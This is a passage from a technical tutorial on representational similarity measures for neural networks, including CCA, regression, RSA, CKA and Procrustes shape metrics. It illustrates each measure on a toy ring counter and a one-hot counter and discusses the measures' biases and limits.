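$h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical weighted sum of $X$'s units, and $x_j$ holds the activations of unit $j$. The weights in the average come from $X$ alone, so swapping the networks can change the score. Morcos and colleagues tested the method on artificial layers of 200 units that shared some directions, up to a rotation, and had weaker independent noise in the rest. As the shared part shrank, the plain average fell sharply, the weighted average barely changed, and the SVCCA score fell by an amount in between.

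Both repairs assume that directions with more variance matter more. Suppose we shrink the one-hot code a hundredfold along the direction that separates even counts from odd ones. That direction then accounts for about 0.005% of the variance, so SVCCA drops it, although a readout with weights a hundred times larger could still recover whether the count is even or odd. The assumption is also doubtful for trained networks. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) found no direct correspondence between a direction's variance in an image network and the information it carries.

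Both variants remain in use. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses projection weighting, and *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) applies SVCCA to language models but replaces the average with a sum of Fisher-transformed correlations. That sum has no upper limit and would be infinite for the two counters.

### Predicting one network from the other

Linear regression asks how well weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the other's activations. For predicting $Y$ from $X$, the share of variance explained is

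$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|Y - XB\|^2}{\|Y\|^2} = \frac{\|Q_X^\top Y\|^2}{\|Y\|^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. Only the predictor appears in whitened form, so strong directions of the target count for more than faint ones. Kornblith and colleagues prove a close link with projection weighting: if one squares both the correlations and the inner products inside the weights, the result is exactly the $R^2$ for predicting the smaller layer from the larger.

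The one-hot code linearly predicts the ring code with $R^2 = 1$. When the ring code predicts the one-hot code, the best linear prediction for count 0 is $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14, -\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ instead of $(1,0,0,0)$. Every entry is off by $\tfrac14$, so the squared errors sum to $\tfrac14$ for this count and, by symmetry, to 1 over all four counts. The centred one-hot matrix has a total sum of squares of 3, so $R^2 = 1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$.

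The missing third is the direction that carries whether the count is odd. The even and odd counts have the same average position on the ring, so any weighted sum of the coordinates also has the same average over both. The ring network still encodes whether the count is odd, but nonlinearly. For a state $(a,b)$, $a^2 - b^2$ is 1 at even counts and −1 at odd ones. The largest entry of each predicted vector is still in the right place, so the count can be recovered from the prediction even though $R^2$ is 2/3.

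*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives the general rule. If a code $f$ equals a linear function $Az$ of another code $z$, plus a constant and a remainder $\varepsilon$ uncorrelated with $z$, then predicting $f$ from $z$ yields

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(A\operatorname{Cov}(z)A^\top)}{\operatorname{tr}(A\operatorname{Cov}(z)A^\top) + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon)}.$$

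This can be arbitrarily small even when $f$ predicts $z$ perfectly. If we stretch the odd–even direction of the one-hot code tenfold, the $R^2$ for predicting the code from the ring falls from $2/(2+1)$ to $2/(2+100)$, or about 0.02. The stretched code still predicts the ring perfectly, and both canonical correlations are still 1.

We therefore need both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) predicts brain recordings from a model and the model from the recordings, then takes the harmonic mean of the two scores. For the counters this would be 0.8. The regressions are also scored on data left out of the fit, and for the counters the score depends on which rows we leave out. The map from one-hot to ring that fit all four counts perfectly was a lookup table with one entry per count. If we leave out every row for count 3,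 the fourth one-hot unit is never on during fitting, and regression with the usual ridge penalty predicts $(0, \tfrac13)$ for count 3, the average of the other three ring states, instead of the correct $(0,-1)$.

### Too few inputs

The one-hot code would have matched any code. Over four counts, a centred unit is a list of four numbers that sum to zero. These lists form a three-dimensional space, which the one-hot units span. If we swap the ring states for counts 1 and 2, both canonical correlations with the one-hot network remain 1. But no linear update can then do the counting, because it would have to send $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$.

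This is a case of the limit described earlier for measures invariant to invertible linear maps, which Kornblith and colleagues prove as follows. Let $X$ and $Y$ have $n$ rows and at least $n$ columns, with linearly independent rows in each. Add further independent rows to both until they become invertible square matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. Then $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and $X'A = Y'$, so the original rows satisfy $XA = Y$. For a measure $s$ that ignores invertible maps and any third code $Z$,

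$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z).$$

CCA also centres the data, so any two networks with $n-1$ independent units after centring get a perfect score on $n$ inputs. For example, one two-unit network might respond to three inputs with the states $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another with $(0,0)$, $(100,0)$ and $(100,1)$. The three states are about equally far apart in the first network, while in the second the last two are a hundred times closer to each other than to the first state. Both canonical correlations are still 1, and regression gives $R^2 = 1$ in both directions, because each set of states forms a triangle and an affine map can turn any triangle into any other.

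Scores rise well before this point. For two unrelated layers of 500 units with normally distributed activations, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is $500/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 for 1,001 inputs and 0.05 for 10,001. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of many similarity measures grows with width relative to the number of inputs. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the rows of one matrix many times, recomputing the score each time, and setting the calibrated score to zero unless the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. At the limit where the score is always 1, shuffling doesn't change it, so the calibrated score is correctly zero. Two counters that run for 4,000 ticks would pass this test, but only because both hidden states depend on the count.

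How much this matters in practice depends on the networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer image network from different random starts, then tried to find each layer's counterpart in another copy by picking the layer with the highest similarity score. Random guessing among the nine layers they used would succeed 11% of the time. Mean canonical correlation succeeded 1.4% of the time, SVCCA 9.9%, projection weighting 11.1% and regression 45.4%. On transformers trained to translate, with hidden states from 75,804 tokens, the same four methods succeeded between 78% and 89% of the time when the states came from just after the normalisation step. Regression dropped to 37% on states from the residual stream. The failures on image networks therefore don't rule out CCA for sequence models, but the choice of hidden state can matter as much as the choice of measure.

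### What a perfect score implies

With enough inputs, a perfect CCA score between layers of equal size means that the best linear readouts from the two layers agree for every target. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider assigning an arbitrary target number to every input and fitting the best linear readout of that target from each network. For CCA, the readout's weights can be as large as necessary, so its output is the projection of the target onto the layer's subspace. Averaging the agreement between the two readouts over random targets and normalising it gives exactly the mean squared canonical correlation when the layers are of equal size.

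A perfect score between layers of equal size thus means that the same information is linearly readable from both on the inputs tested. If the sizes differ, it means only that any linear readout of the smaller layer can also be obtained from the larger one. For example, the one-hot and ring counters score 1, but a linear readout can compute the parity of the count only from the one-hot network. The score also doesn't depend on how large the readout weights must be, so a direction with tiny activations counts as much as any other, even if a little noise would obscure it.

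CCA and regression don't show how a network computes the information it holds. A transformer that recounts all past ticks at every position could hold the same four vectors as the ring network, and it would match that network perfectly under CCA and under regression in both directions. CCA is even insensitive to rotation, the operation the ring network uses to count. Morcos and colleagues simulated a recurrent network that only rotates its state, ran it from 1,000 random starting points, and used CCA to compare the states at each step with those at the final step. All steps came out as equivalent, because the states at each step differ from the final ones by a linear map.

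A low score is just as hard to interpret, because it rules out a linear relation between the codes but not a conjugacy through a nonlinear $h$. Morcos and colleagues trained one group of image classifiers on correct labels and another on a fixed set of shuffled labels. In the later layers, networks that had memorised the same shuffled labels were as dissimilar from one another as from networks trained on the correct labels. The memorising networks may have memorised in different ways, or in similar ways with codes that no linear map relates.

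Neither CCA nor regression tests whether a network uses the information it contains, because the fit does not involve later layers. Csiszárik and colleagues used the best linear fit to map one image network's activations onto another's, then fed the result into the second network's remaining layers. Accuracy fell sharply at several layers, although maps trained on the second network's outputs did much better. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which Avitan and Golan (2025) generated data from a known model and tried to identify that model among several candidates. The candidate with the best linear fit was often not the one that generated the data.

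## Representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced to neuroscience in 2008, measures the distance between a network's responses to every pair of inputs, then compares these distances across the two networks. Unlike CCA and regression, it doesn't fit a map from one network's units to the other's. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is similar but uses dot products instead of distances, and has become a standard choice in machine learning.

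### Comparing tables of distances

RSA first builds a table for each network with one row and one column per input. Each entry is the dissimilarity between the network's states for two inputs. With squared distances, the tables for the counters are

$$D_{\text{ring}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&2&4&2\\ 2&0&2&4\\ 4&2&0&2\\ 2&4&2&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D_{\text{one-hot}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&2&2&2\\ 2&0&2&2\\ 2&2&0&2\\ 2&2&2&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

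The tables have the same size although the networks do not, so nobody has to match units.

The second step compares the tables. One option is their cosine, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two tables' norms. For the counters this gives $64/(\sqrt{96}\,\sqrt{48}) = 0.943$. Another common option is the correlation between the entries above the diagonal, which first subtracts their mean. All six one-hot distances equal 2, so the subtraction leaves only zeros and the correlation is undefined. Rank correlation is undefined for the same reason.

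The choice of dissimilarity also matters, because rotating a code leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change the correlations between states. Many studies use one minus the correlation between two states across units, as *NeuroLens* (2026) does for brain recordings from different days. In the ring network, the states for counts 0 and 3 are $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Subtracting each state's mean across units turns both into $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, so their dissimilarity is zero. If we rotate the whole code by an eighth of a circle, the states for counts 0 and 2 each have two equal entries, so their correlations with other states are undefined.

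### Centered kernel alignment

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two centred activation matrices. The centred Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain the dot products between all pairs of inputs, and linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(KL) = \|Y^\top X\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe the score as the cosine of the angle between $K$ and $L$. The second formula needs only products between units, which saves memory when there are far more inputs than units. For the counters, the trace is 4 and the norms are $\sqrt8$ and $\sqrt3$, so CKA is 0.816.

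A rotation $Q$ has no effect, because $XQ(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Scaling $X$ by $a$ multiplies $K$ and its norm by $a^2$, which cancels. A general linear map $A$ turns $K$ into $XAA^\top X^\top$, and this usually changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues show which changes matter most by writing CKA in terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, $\mu_j$ and unit eigenvectors $u_i$, $v_j$ of $K$ and $L$:

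$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

Without the eigenvalues, the numerator would be the sum of squared canonical correlations. CKA weights each pair of directions by the variance they carry. The ring network has two directions with eigenvalue 2, and the one-hot network has three with eigenvalue 1. They share two directions. The one-hot network's third direction, which separates odd counts from even ones, adds only to the denominator. If we stretch it tenfold, CKA falls from 0.816 to 0.014. If we shrink it a hundredfold instead, CKA rises to 1.000 after rounding. Both canonical correlations stay at 1 throughout.

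This weighting helped in the layer-matching test on image networks, where linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, more than twice as often as regression. Linear CKA had no such advantage on transformers.

A perfect linear CKA score means that $K$ and $L$ are proportional, so the two codes differ only by a rotation or reflection, a uniform scaling and a translation, apart from any units that never vary. Any linear readout of one network can be reproduced from the other, and the size of the weights changes by the same factor for every readout. This guarantee is stronger than that of a perfect CCA score, but it covers only the states on the tested inputs. Like other geometric measures, CKA treats trajectories as static traces, as *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) puts it.

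### How centring turns one into the other

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that RSA on squared distances becomes linear CKA after one extra step. Squared distances and dot products are related by

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

Centring a table means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding the mean of the whole table. The term $K_{ii}$ is constant along a row and $K_{jj}$ is constant along a column, so centring removes both. This leaves $-2$ times the centred Gram matrix, and the factor of $-2$ cancels in the cosine.

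Every row of the ring table has mean 2, so centring subtracts 2 from each entry; in the one-hot table it subtracts 1.5. The cosine between the centred tables is $16/(\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{12}) = 0.816$, which equals the CKA score. The centred one-hot table has −1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. CKA includes the diagonal, but correlation-based RSA leaves it out, so the remaining one-hot entries are all equal and RSA has no variation to correlate.

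Without centring, even unrelated codes can look somewhat similar, because distances are never negative. Suppose one network places three inputs at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 0. The cosine between their squared distances, $(1,4,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$, is 1/3, although their CKA is zero. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, notes that no arrangement of three points in the plane gets the uncentred score below 1/3, but leaves open whether researchers should always centre. The choice of version affects practical comparisons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a study of many models in which raw RSA and CKA scores correlated at only 0.64.

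The equivalence extends to nonlinear kernels, which replace the dot product with another measure of similarity. The most common is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which treats all distances well above the width $\sigma$ as nearly the same. With $\sigma$ at 0.8 times the median distance, the counters score 0.936. At 0.2 times the median, they score 1.000 after rounding, because each state is then similar only to itself and both Gram matrices are almost the identity. Any two codes with well-separated states would score the same. The narrow kernel was also less reliable in the layer-matching test, at 80.6%.

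### Many units and few inputs

The equal distances of the one-hot code are also typical of noise. In a network with very many units whose activations are random and independent, any two states lie about equally far apart. Compared with the ring network on four inputs, such a network would score about 0.943 on uncentred RSA and 0.816 on CKA, as the one-hot counter does. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the RSA score for a network dominated by such noise and describes it as suppressed, but the formula gives 0.943 for the ring network.

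The same effect inflates CKA whenever units outnumber inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated random matrices with $n$ inputs and $p_1$ and $p_2$ units:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p_1p_2}{\sqrt{\left(p_1^2+(n+1)p_1\right)\left(p_2^2+(n+1)p_2\right)}}.$$

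For two layers of 500 units, this value is 0.83 with 100 inputs, 0.33 with 1,001 and 0.05 with 10,001. The bias comes from the diagonal of each Gram matrix, which contains every state's dot product with itself. These entries are positive in both networks even if the networks have nothing in common.

The correction sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring to match. For $i \neq j$, the entry $a_{ij}$ of a Gram matrix with zero diagonal becomes

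$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} a_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} a_{kl}.$$

The debiased score is the cosine between the two corrected matrices. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated data. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a related estimator to compute CKA in small batches, so the activations for a whole dataset don't have to fit in memory.

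Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing brain recordings from people looking at images with the layers of two image networks. For brain scans of three people viewing 720 images, standard CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing of images and brain responses than with a random one. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for the correct pairing in several brain areas. It also recovered the known correspondence between early visual areas and early layers. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, debiased CKA showed no alignment, which may reflect noise or preprocessing.

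Debiasing does not remove every sampling problem. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), Chun, Canatar and colleagues point out that the usual methods correct for a limited number of inputs but not for recording only some of the neurons. This matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit. The number of inputs needed also depends on the kernel. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), scores between image models stabilized with about 10,000 images for linear CKA and about 30,000 for CKA with a narrow RBF kernel.

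Searching over layers inflates scores further. Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which rises with the number of pairs even if no pair is related. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by comparing that score with the highest scores obtained after randomly shuffling the inputs. With this correction, the apparent trend for larger vision and language models to become more alike largely disappeared under CKA, but the models still agreed on which inputs are near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also agree on larger-scale connections between inputs, but much less on the distances between them. CKA and RSA compare those distances or equivalent quantities, so they can miss structure that two networks share.

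### High-variance directions

The eigenvalues in the CKA formula enter as products, so a direction's influence grows with the square of its variance. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens if one replaces a single principal component, the $k$-th, with noise of equal variance:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

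If one component carries 90% of the variance and another the remaining 10%, replacing the smaller one with noise still leaves CKA at $0.81/0.82 = 0.988$.

The smaller components can matter a lot in practice. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two models with different random seeds. CKA did not detect the change until they had deleted 97% of the components, when a linear classifier's accuracy at judging sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Projection-weighted CCA detected it at about 55%, when accuracy was still 75%. CKA did better on a different test. Unlike projection-weighted CCA, it correctly rated layer 7 of one model as closer to layer 7 of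 another than to layers 4 or 10. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar deletion result for an image network, where CKA's detection threshold was 99%.

Cloos and colleagues also started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise its similarity to brain recordings from monkeys. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots. The synthetic data reached a CKA score near 1, but a linear decoder identified the attended feature less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recordings. No single threshold for a good score held across datasets and measures. They also compared the recordings with recurrent networks trained on the same task, and found that which networks were most similar depended on the measure.

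A high CKA score is therefore good evidence that two networks share their highest-variance directions, but we can infer little from it about the others. Training can also give a feature more variance than we would expect from its role in the task.

### Changing the score without changing the function

Low scores can be equally misleading. Suppose we give the ring network a third unit, which is 0 at even counts and 10 at odd counts and which the decoder ignores. The original two units and the output stay the same, and the new network is conjugate to the old one on the states they reach. But the CKA score between the two networks is only 0.03, because the unused unit accounts for almost all the variance. *Contravariance Theory* describes more generally how activity irrelevant to the task can make the RSA tables of functionally equivalent networks arbitrarily different. Copying units also changes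 the CKA score. If we replace the original network's first unit with 100 copies of it, the score between the resulting network and the original is only 0.71.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general result about such changes. They take a set of centred states $x$, leave a share $\rho$ of them where they are, and move the rest a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the modified states tends to

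$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the unmoved states}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

In the ring example, the new unit moves the odd counts and leaves counts 0 and 2 in place. Those two states average to zero, so the limit is zero. The theorem also covers a single outlier. With one outlier among 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 1/10,000, so one state that lies far enough away can make the score very low.

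Davari and colleagues then retrained an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy to keep its outputs while matching a chosen table of CKA scores between its layers. Making all the layers look similar lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and making them all look different lowered it by 0.5. They also produced tables that looked like a goblin or a Christmas tree, with accuracy above 85%. In the network whose layers had become similar, they found that retraining had pushed part of a single class away from the other images, as the theorem would suggest.

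Ordinary training does not optimise for a CKA score, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may be rare in practice. But they cite work showing that a few dominant inputs caused the high similarity between late layers in large image networks. They also found high CKA scores between the early layers of three networks whose filters looked very different: a trained classifier, a network that had memorised random labels, and an untrained network. It is not safe to draw conclusions about function from a high or low CKA score without further checks.

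### Time points, tokens and averages

For an image classifier, each row of the activation matrix usually stands for one image. For a sequence model, a researcher has to choose. Rows can be ticks, tokens, whole sequences or averages over repeated trials, and this choice can change the result even for the counters:

| Measure | One row per count | Eight ticks | Very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of squared distances | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
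| Linear CKA | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Correlation of squared distances | undefined | 0.730 | 0.816 |
| Debiased CKA | undefined | 0.730 | 0.816 |

With one row per count, the one-hot network's distances are all equal. With more ticks, each count recurs, so the table also includes pairs of ticks with the same state. These pairs add the variation in distance that the last two measures need.

Researchers usually stack recorded time courses. Cloos and colleagues averaged one set of monkey recordings over trials of the same condition and over 50-millisecond windows, which gave 15 time points for each of 72 conditions, or 1,080 rows. Averaging over trials reduces noise but also removes anything that differs between trials of the same condition, such as the subject's decision. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* instead builds a separate distance table over stimuli at each time point,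 compares the tables by rank correlation, and averages the results. This avoids comparing states from different times but discards how far the state moves between them. For responses to movies, *Long-Range Feedback Spiking Network Captures Dynamic and Static Representations* (2023) proposes a version of RSA that keeps the temporal relations between successive stimuli.

With language models, one can similarly take every token as a row or keep only the last token of each text. Hidden states at different positions may not be comparable. In recurrent language models, Morcos and colleagues found that CCA often detected little linear similarity between hidden states at different steps of the sequence. A comparison over all tokens may therefore depend heavily on position, while a comparison over final tokens leaves out the hidden states at earlier tokens.

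Neighbouring time points tend to resemble each other, which can also make unrelated networks look similar. Suppose the states of two networks drift independently, with a small random change in each of 500 units at every step. With this many units, the squared distance between any two states of a network is roughly proportional to the time between them. Both distance tables therefore have nearly the same pattern, and over a long run CKA is about 0.99, although the networks have nothing in common except that they drift at random. Debiasing does not help, because the agreement lies mostly off the diagonal, and longer recordings do not help either.

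Shuffling the time points of one network makes this worse, because it destroys the drift and produces very low chance scores, so the real score looks highly significant. Gröger and colleagues state that their correction assumes shuffling the rows leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged if the networks are unrelated. Drifting states violate this assumption. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) shuffles blocks of consecutive time points instead, which preserves correlations that fade within a block. For drift that lasts a whole run, a better baseline pairs one network's run on one sequence with the other network's run on a different sequence of the same length. Both runs keep their drift but no longer share the same inputs.

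The number of independent runs therefore matters more than the number of time points. In simulations of a related kernel test, *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) found that measuring each run at more time points did not make dependence easier to detect. Ten runs of 1,000 time points each can contain far less evidence than 10,000 separate sequences, even though both produce an activation matrix with 10,000 rows.

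## Procrustes distance and shape metrics

CKA compares two tables of dot products and never lines up the networks' states. Procrustes distance does line them up, by rotating or reflecting one network's set of states as a rigid body until it lies as close as possible to the other's. For centred activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ with equally many columns,

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|X - YQ\|.$$

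If one network has fewer units, we can give it silent ones, which are columns of zeros.

### Finding the best rotation

Expanding the square gives

$$\|X - YQ\|^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\operatorname{tr}(X^\top Y Q),$$

and only the last term depends on $Q$. Write the singular value decomposition of the cross-product as $X^\top Y = USV^\top$, with singular values $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $S$. The trace then equals $\operatorname{tr}(SZ)$, where $Z = V^\top QU$ is again a rotation or reflection. No entry of such a matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when $Z$ is the identity. The best choice is therefore $Q = VU^\top$, a result that Peter Schönemann published in 1966, and

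$$d(X,Y)^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\sum_i \sigma_i.$$

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) notes that this form needs no silent units, because the cross-product is defined even when the two populations differ in size.

For the counters, the squared norms are 4 and 3 and both singular values are $\sqrt2$, so the distance is $\sqrt{7-4\sqrt2} = 1.16$. Doubling every activation in the ring network raises it to 2.77. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts this sensitivity to scale with the angular version, which has none:

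$$\theta(X,Y) = \arccos\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}.$$

The fraction is $2\sqrt2/(2\sqrt3) = 0.816$, which gives an angle of 0.615 radians, or about 35 degrees. The largest possible angle is 90 degrees.

The four ring states form a square, and the four one-hot states form a regular tetrahedron. Seen along the line through the midpoints of two opposite edges, a tetrahedron has a square outline, and the best rotation aligns that outline with the ring. The remaining gap is mostly the tetrahedron's depth along that line, which is the direction that separates odd counts from even ones.

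Linear CKA also gave 0.816, but only because all the directions within each counter carry equal variance. Procrustes adds up the singular values of $X^\top Y$ while CKA adds up their squares, so weak directions count for more in Procrustes. If we stretch the one-hot network's odd–even direction tenfold, CKA falls to 0.014 and the Procrustes cosine only to 0.140. In the earlier example, where noise replaced a component with 10% of the variance, CKA is 0.988 but the Procrustes cosine is 0.9. The two measures converge near a perfect score, and *Contravariance Theory* proves that almost perfect linear CKA guarantees a good Procrustes alignment after rescaling.

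Like CKA, Procrustes distance is unreliable when units far outnumber inputs.

### A family of distances

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) treats Procrustes distance as one of a family of distances. Each specifies how to preprocess the activations and which transformations may align them. The distance is the difference that remains after the best alignment.

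The strictest member allows only reorderings of the units. The best it can do for the centred counters is to pair the first ring unit with the one-hot unit for count 0 and the second with the unit for count 1. The cosine is then 0.577, an angle of 0.955 radians. Allowing all rotations and reflections gives Procrustes distance. To ignore more than rotations, Williams and colleagues first whiten the activations, wholly or in part:

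$$X_\alpha = X\left(\alpha I + (1-\alpha)(X^\top X)^{-1/2}\right), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this changes nothing. At $\alpha = 0$ it whitens fully, and for layers of equal size the angle becomes the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. For the counters the angle is still 0.615 radians, although both canonical correlations are 1, because the one-hot network has a third direction with no counterpart in the ring network, which increases the distance.

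Shape metrics can give different distances depending on whether they allow reflections, which classical shape analysis forbids. A ring network that turns clockwise is a mirror image of the original, so the Procrustes distance between them is zero when we allow reflections. If we allow only rotations, every rotation gives a cosine of exactly 0, so the angular distance between the two rings is the largest possible. Adding one silent unit to both networks brings the distance back to zero, because a rotation in three dimensions can turn the plane over.

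### The triangle inequality

Every member of the family satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from $X$ to $Z$ is never more than the distance from $X$ to $Y$ plus the distance from $Y$ to $Z$. Suppose $Q_1$ best aligns $Y$ to $X$, and $Q_2$ best aligns $Z$ to $Y$. Then

$$d(X,Z) \le \|X - ZQ_2Q_1\| \le \|X - YQ_1\| + \|YQ_1 - ZQ_2Q_1\| = d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z).$$

The first step holds because $Q_2Q_1$ is an allowed alignment, though perhaps not the best one. The last step holds because $Q_1$ preserves distances. General invertible maps do not preserve distances, so the family handles them by whitening beforehand.

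Some other measures, such as one minus the mean canonical correlation, violate the triangle inequality. By that measure, the one-hot network is at distance 0 from both the ring network and the ring code with the states for counts 1 and 2 swapped. But the canonical correlations between the two ring codes are 1 and 0, so their distance is 0.5. The angular distances satisfy the inequality, at 0.615 from the one-hot network to either ring code and 1.047 between the ring codes.

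Without the arccosine, the Procrustes score can violate the triangle inequality even for networks of equal size. If $Y$ lies midway between $X$ and $Z$, at an angle of 0.2 radians from each, then one minus the cosine is 0.020 from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $Z$, but 0.079 from $X$ to $Z$, nearly twice the sum of the other two. Using one minus the cosine, Williams and colleagues found violations in 17 of 1,128 pairs among 48 mouse brain regions, and in about 10% of 100,000 random pairs of image networks. RSA with rank correlation violated the inequality for 14 of the brain pairs.

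Clustering networks relies on the triangle inequality. Clustering methods commonly group $X$ with $Z$ because both are close to $Y$, which makes little sense if $X$ and $Z$ can still be far apart. In the brain data, replacing one minus the cosine with the angle changed the tree that hierarchical clustering produced; the two trees were about 85% similar. Williams and colleagues also represented each network as a point in Euclidean space. With about 20 dimensions, 95% of the angles stayed within about 5% of their true values for the brain regions and 10% for the image networks. They could use these points to predict an image network's test accuracy moderately well, even from its first layer alone.

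A small distance between two networks' codes does not show that the networks run the same algorithm. The triangle inequality guarantees that the distances are consistent with one another, whatever the networks do with those codes. In a chain of near matches, it limits how fast the codes can drift apart but does not prevent the drift. It can even force the wrong grouping. The ring counter and the one-hot counter are conjugate on the states they reach, but any network within 0.1 radians of the ring counter must be at least 0.515 radians from the one-hot counter, so a tight cluster around one excludes the other. Williams and colleagues themselves warn that geometry may be only loosely tied to the algorithm.

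### Matching individual units

A measure that ignores rotations cannot tell whether individual units mean anything. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, therefore went back to reorderings and extended them to networks of different sizes. Their score is

$$\max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i, y_j),$$

where $P$ has no negative entries, each of its rows sums to $1/N_x$ and each of its columns to $1/N_y$. Each unit thus has an equal share of its network's weight to distribute among partners in the other. In the counters, each ring unit must take on two one-hot units' worth. It correlates at 0.816 with one of them and at zero with the other, so the score is 0.408. Turning the ring code by an eighth of a circle lowers this to 0.289, although the network counts as before and its Procrustes distance from the one-hot network does not change.

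Matching every unit to its best partner favours wide networks. Khosla and Williams describe two three-unit networks with nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains both. Under best-partner matching, each small network scores 1 with the large one, while the two small networks score 0 with each other. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 with the large one.

They then used the score to test whether trained networks learn similar units or only similar geometry. They took two image networks, gradually rotated the activations of one, and recomputed the score at each step. The score was highest with no rotation and fell as the rotation grew. This held in early and late layers, and for networks that differed in random seed, architecture or training images. The individual units therefore match more closely than chance would predict, though the match is far from perfect.

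A likely reason is that nonlinearities act on one unit at a time. The common ReLU nonlinearity passes positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, so each unit puts a kink into the next layer's activity where its input crosses zero. *Contravariance Theory* shows that no invertible affine map can remove such a kink. If affine maps relate two networks exactly both before and after a nonlinearity, then every unit that the task uses must match a unit in the other network, up to scaling. In a transformer, this result applies to the feed-forward and attention branches but not to the residual stream, which has no preferred axes.

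Another theorem relies on a weaker assumption. If two networks have no redundant units and their last layers agree up to an affine map, then their units must also match in the earlier layers, except for a negligible set of weights. Whether trained networks come close enough to having no redundant units is an open question, but the measured agreement between units suggests that many do not.

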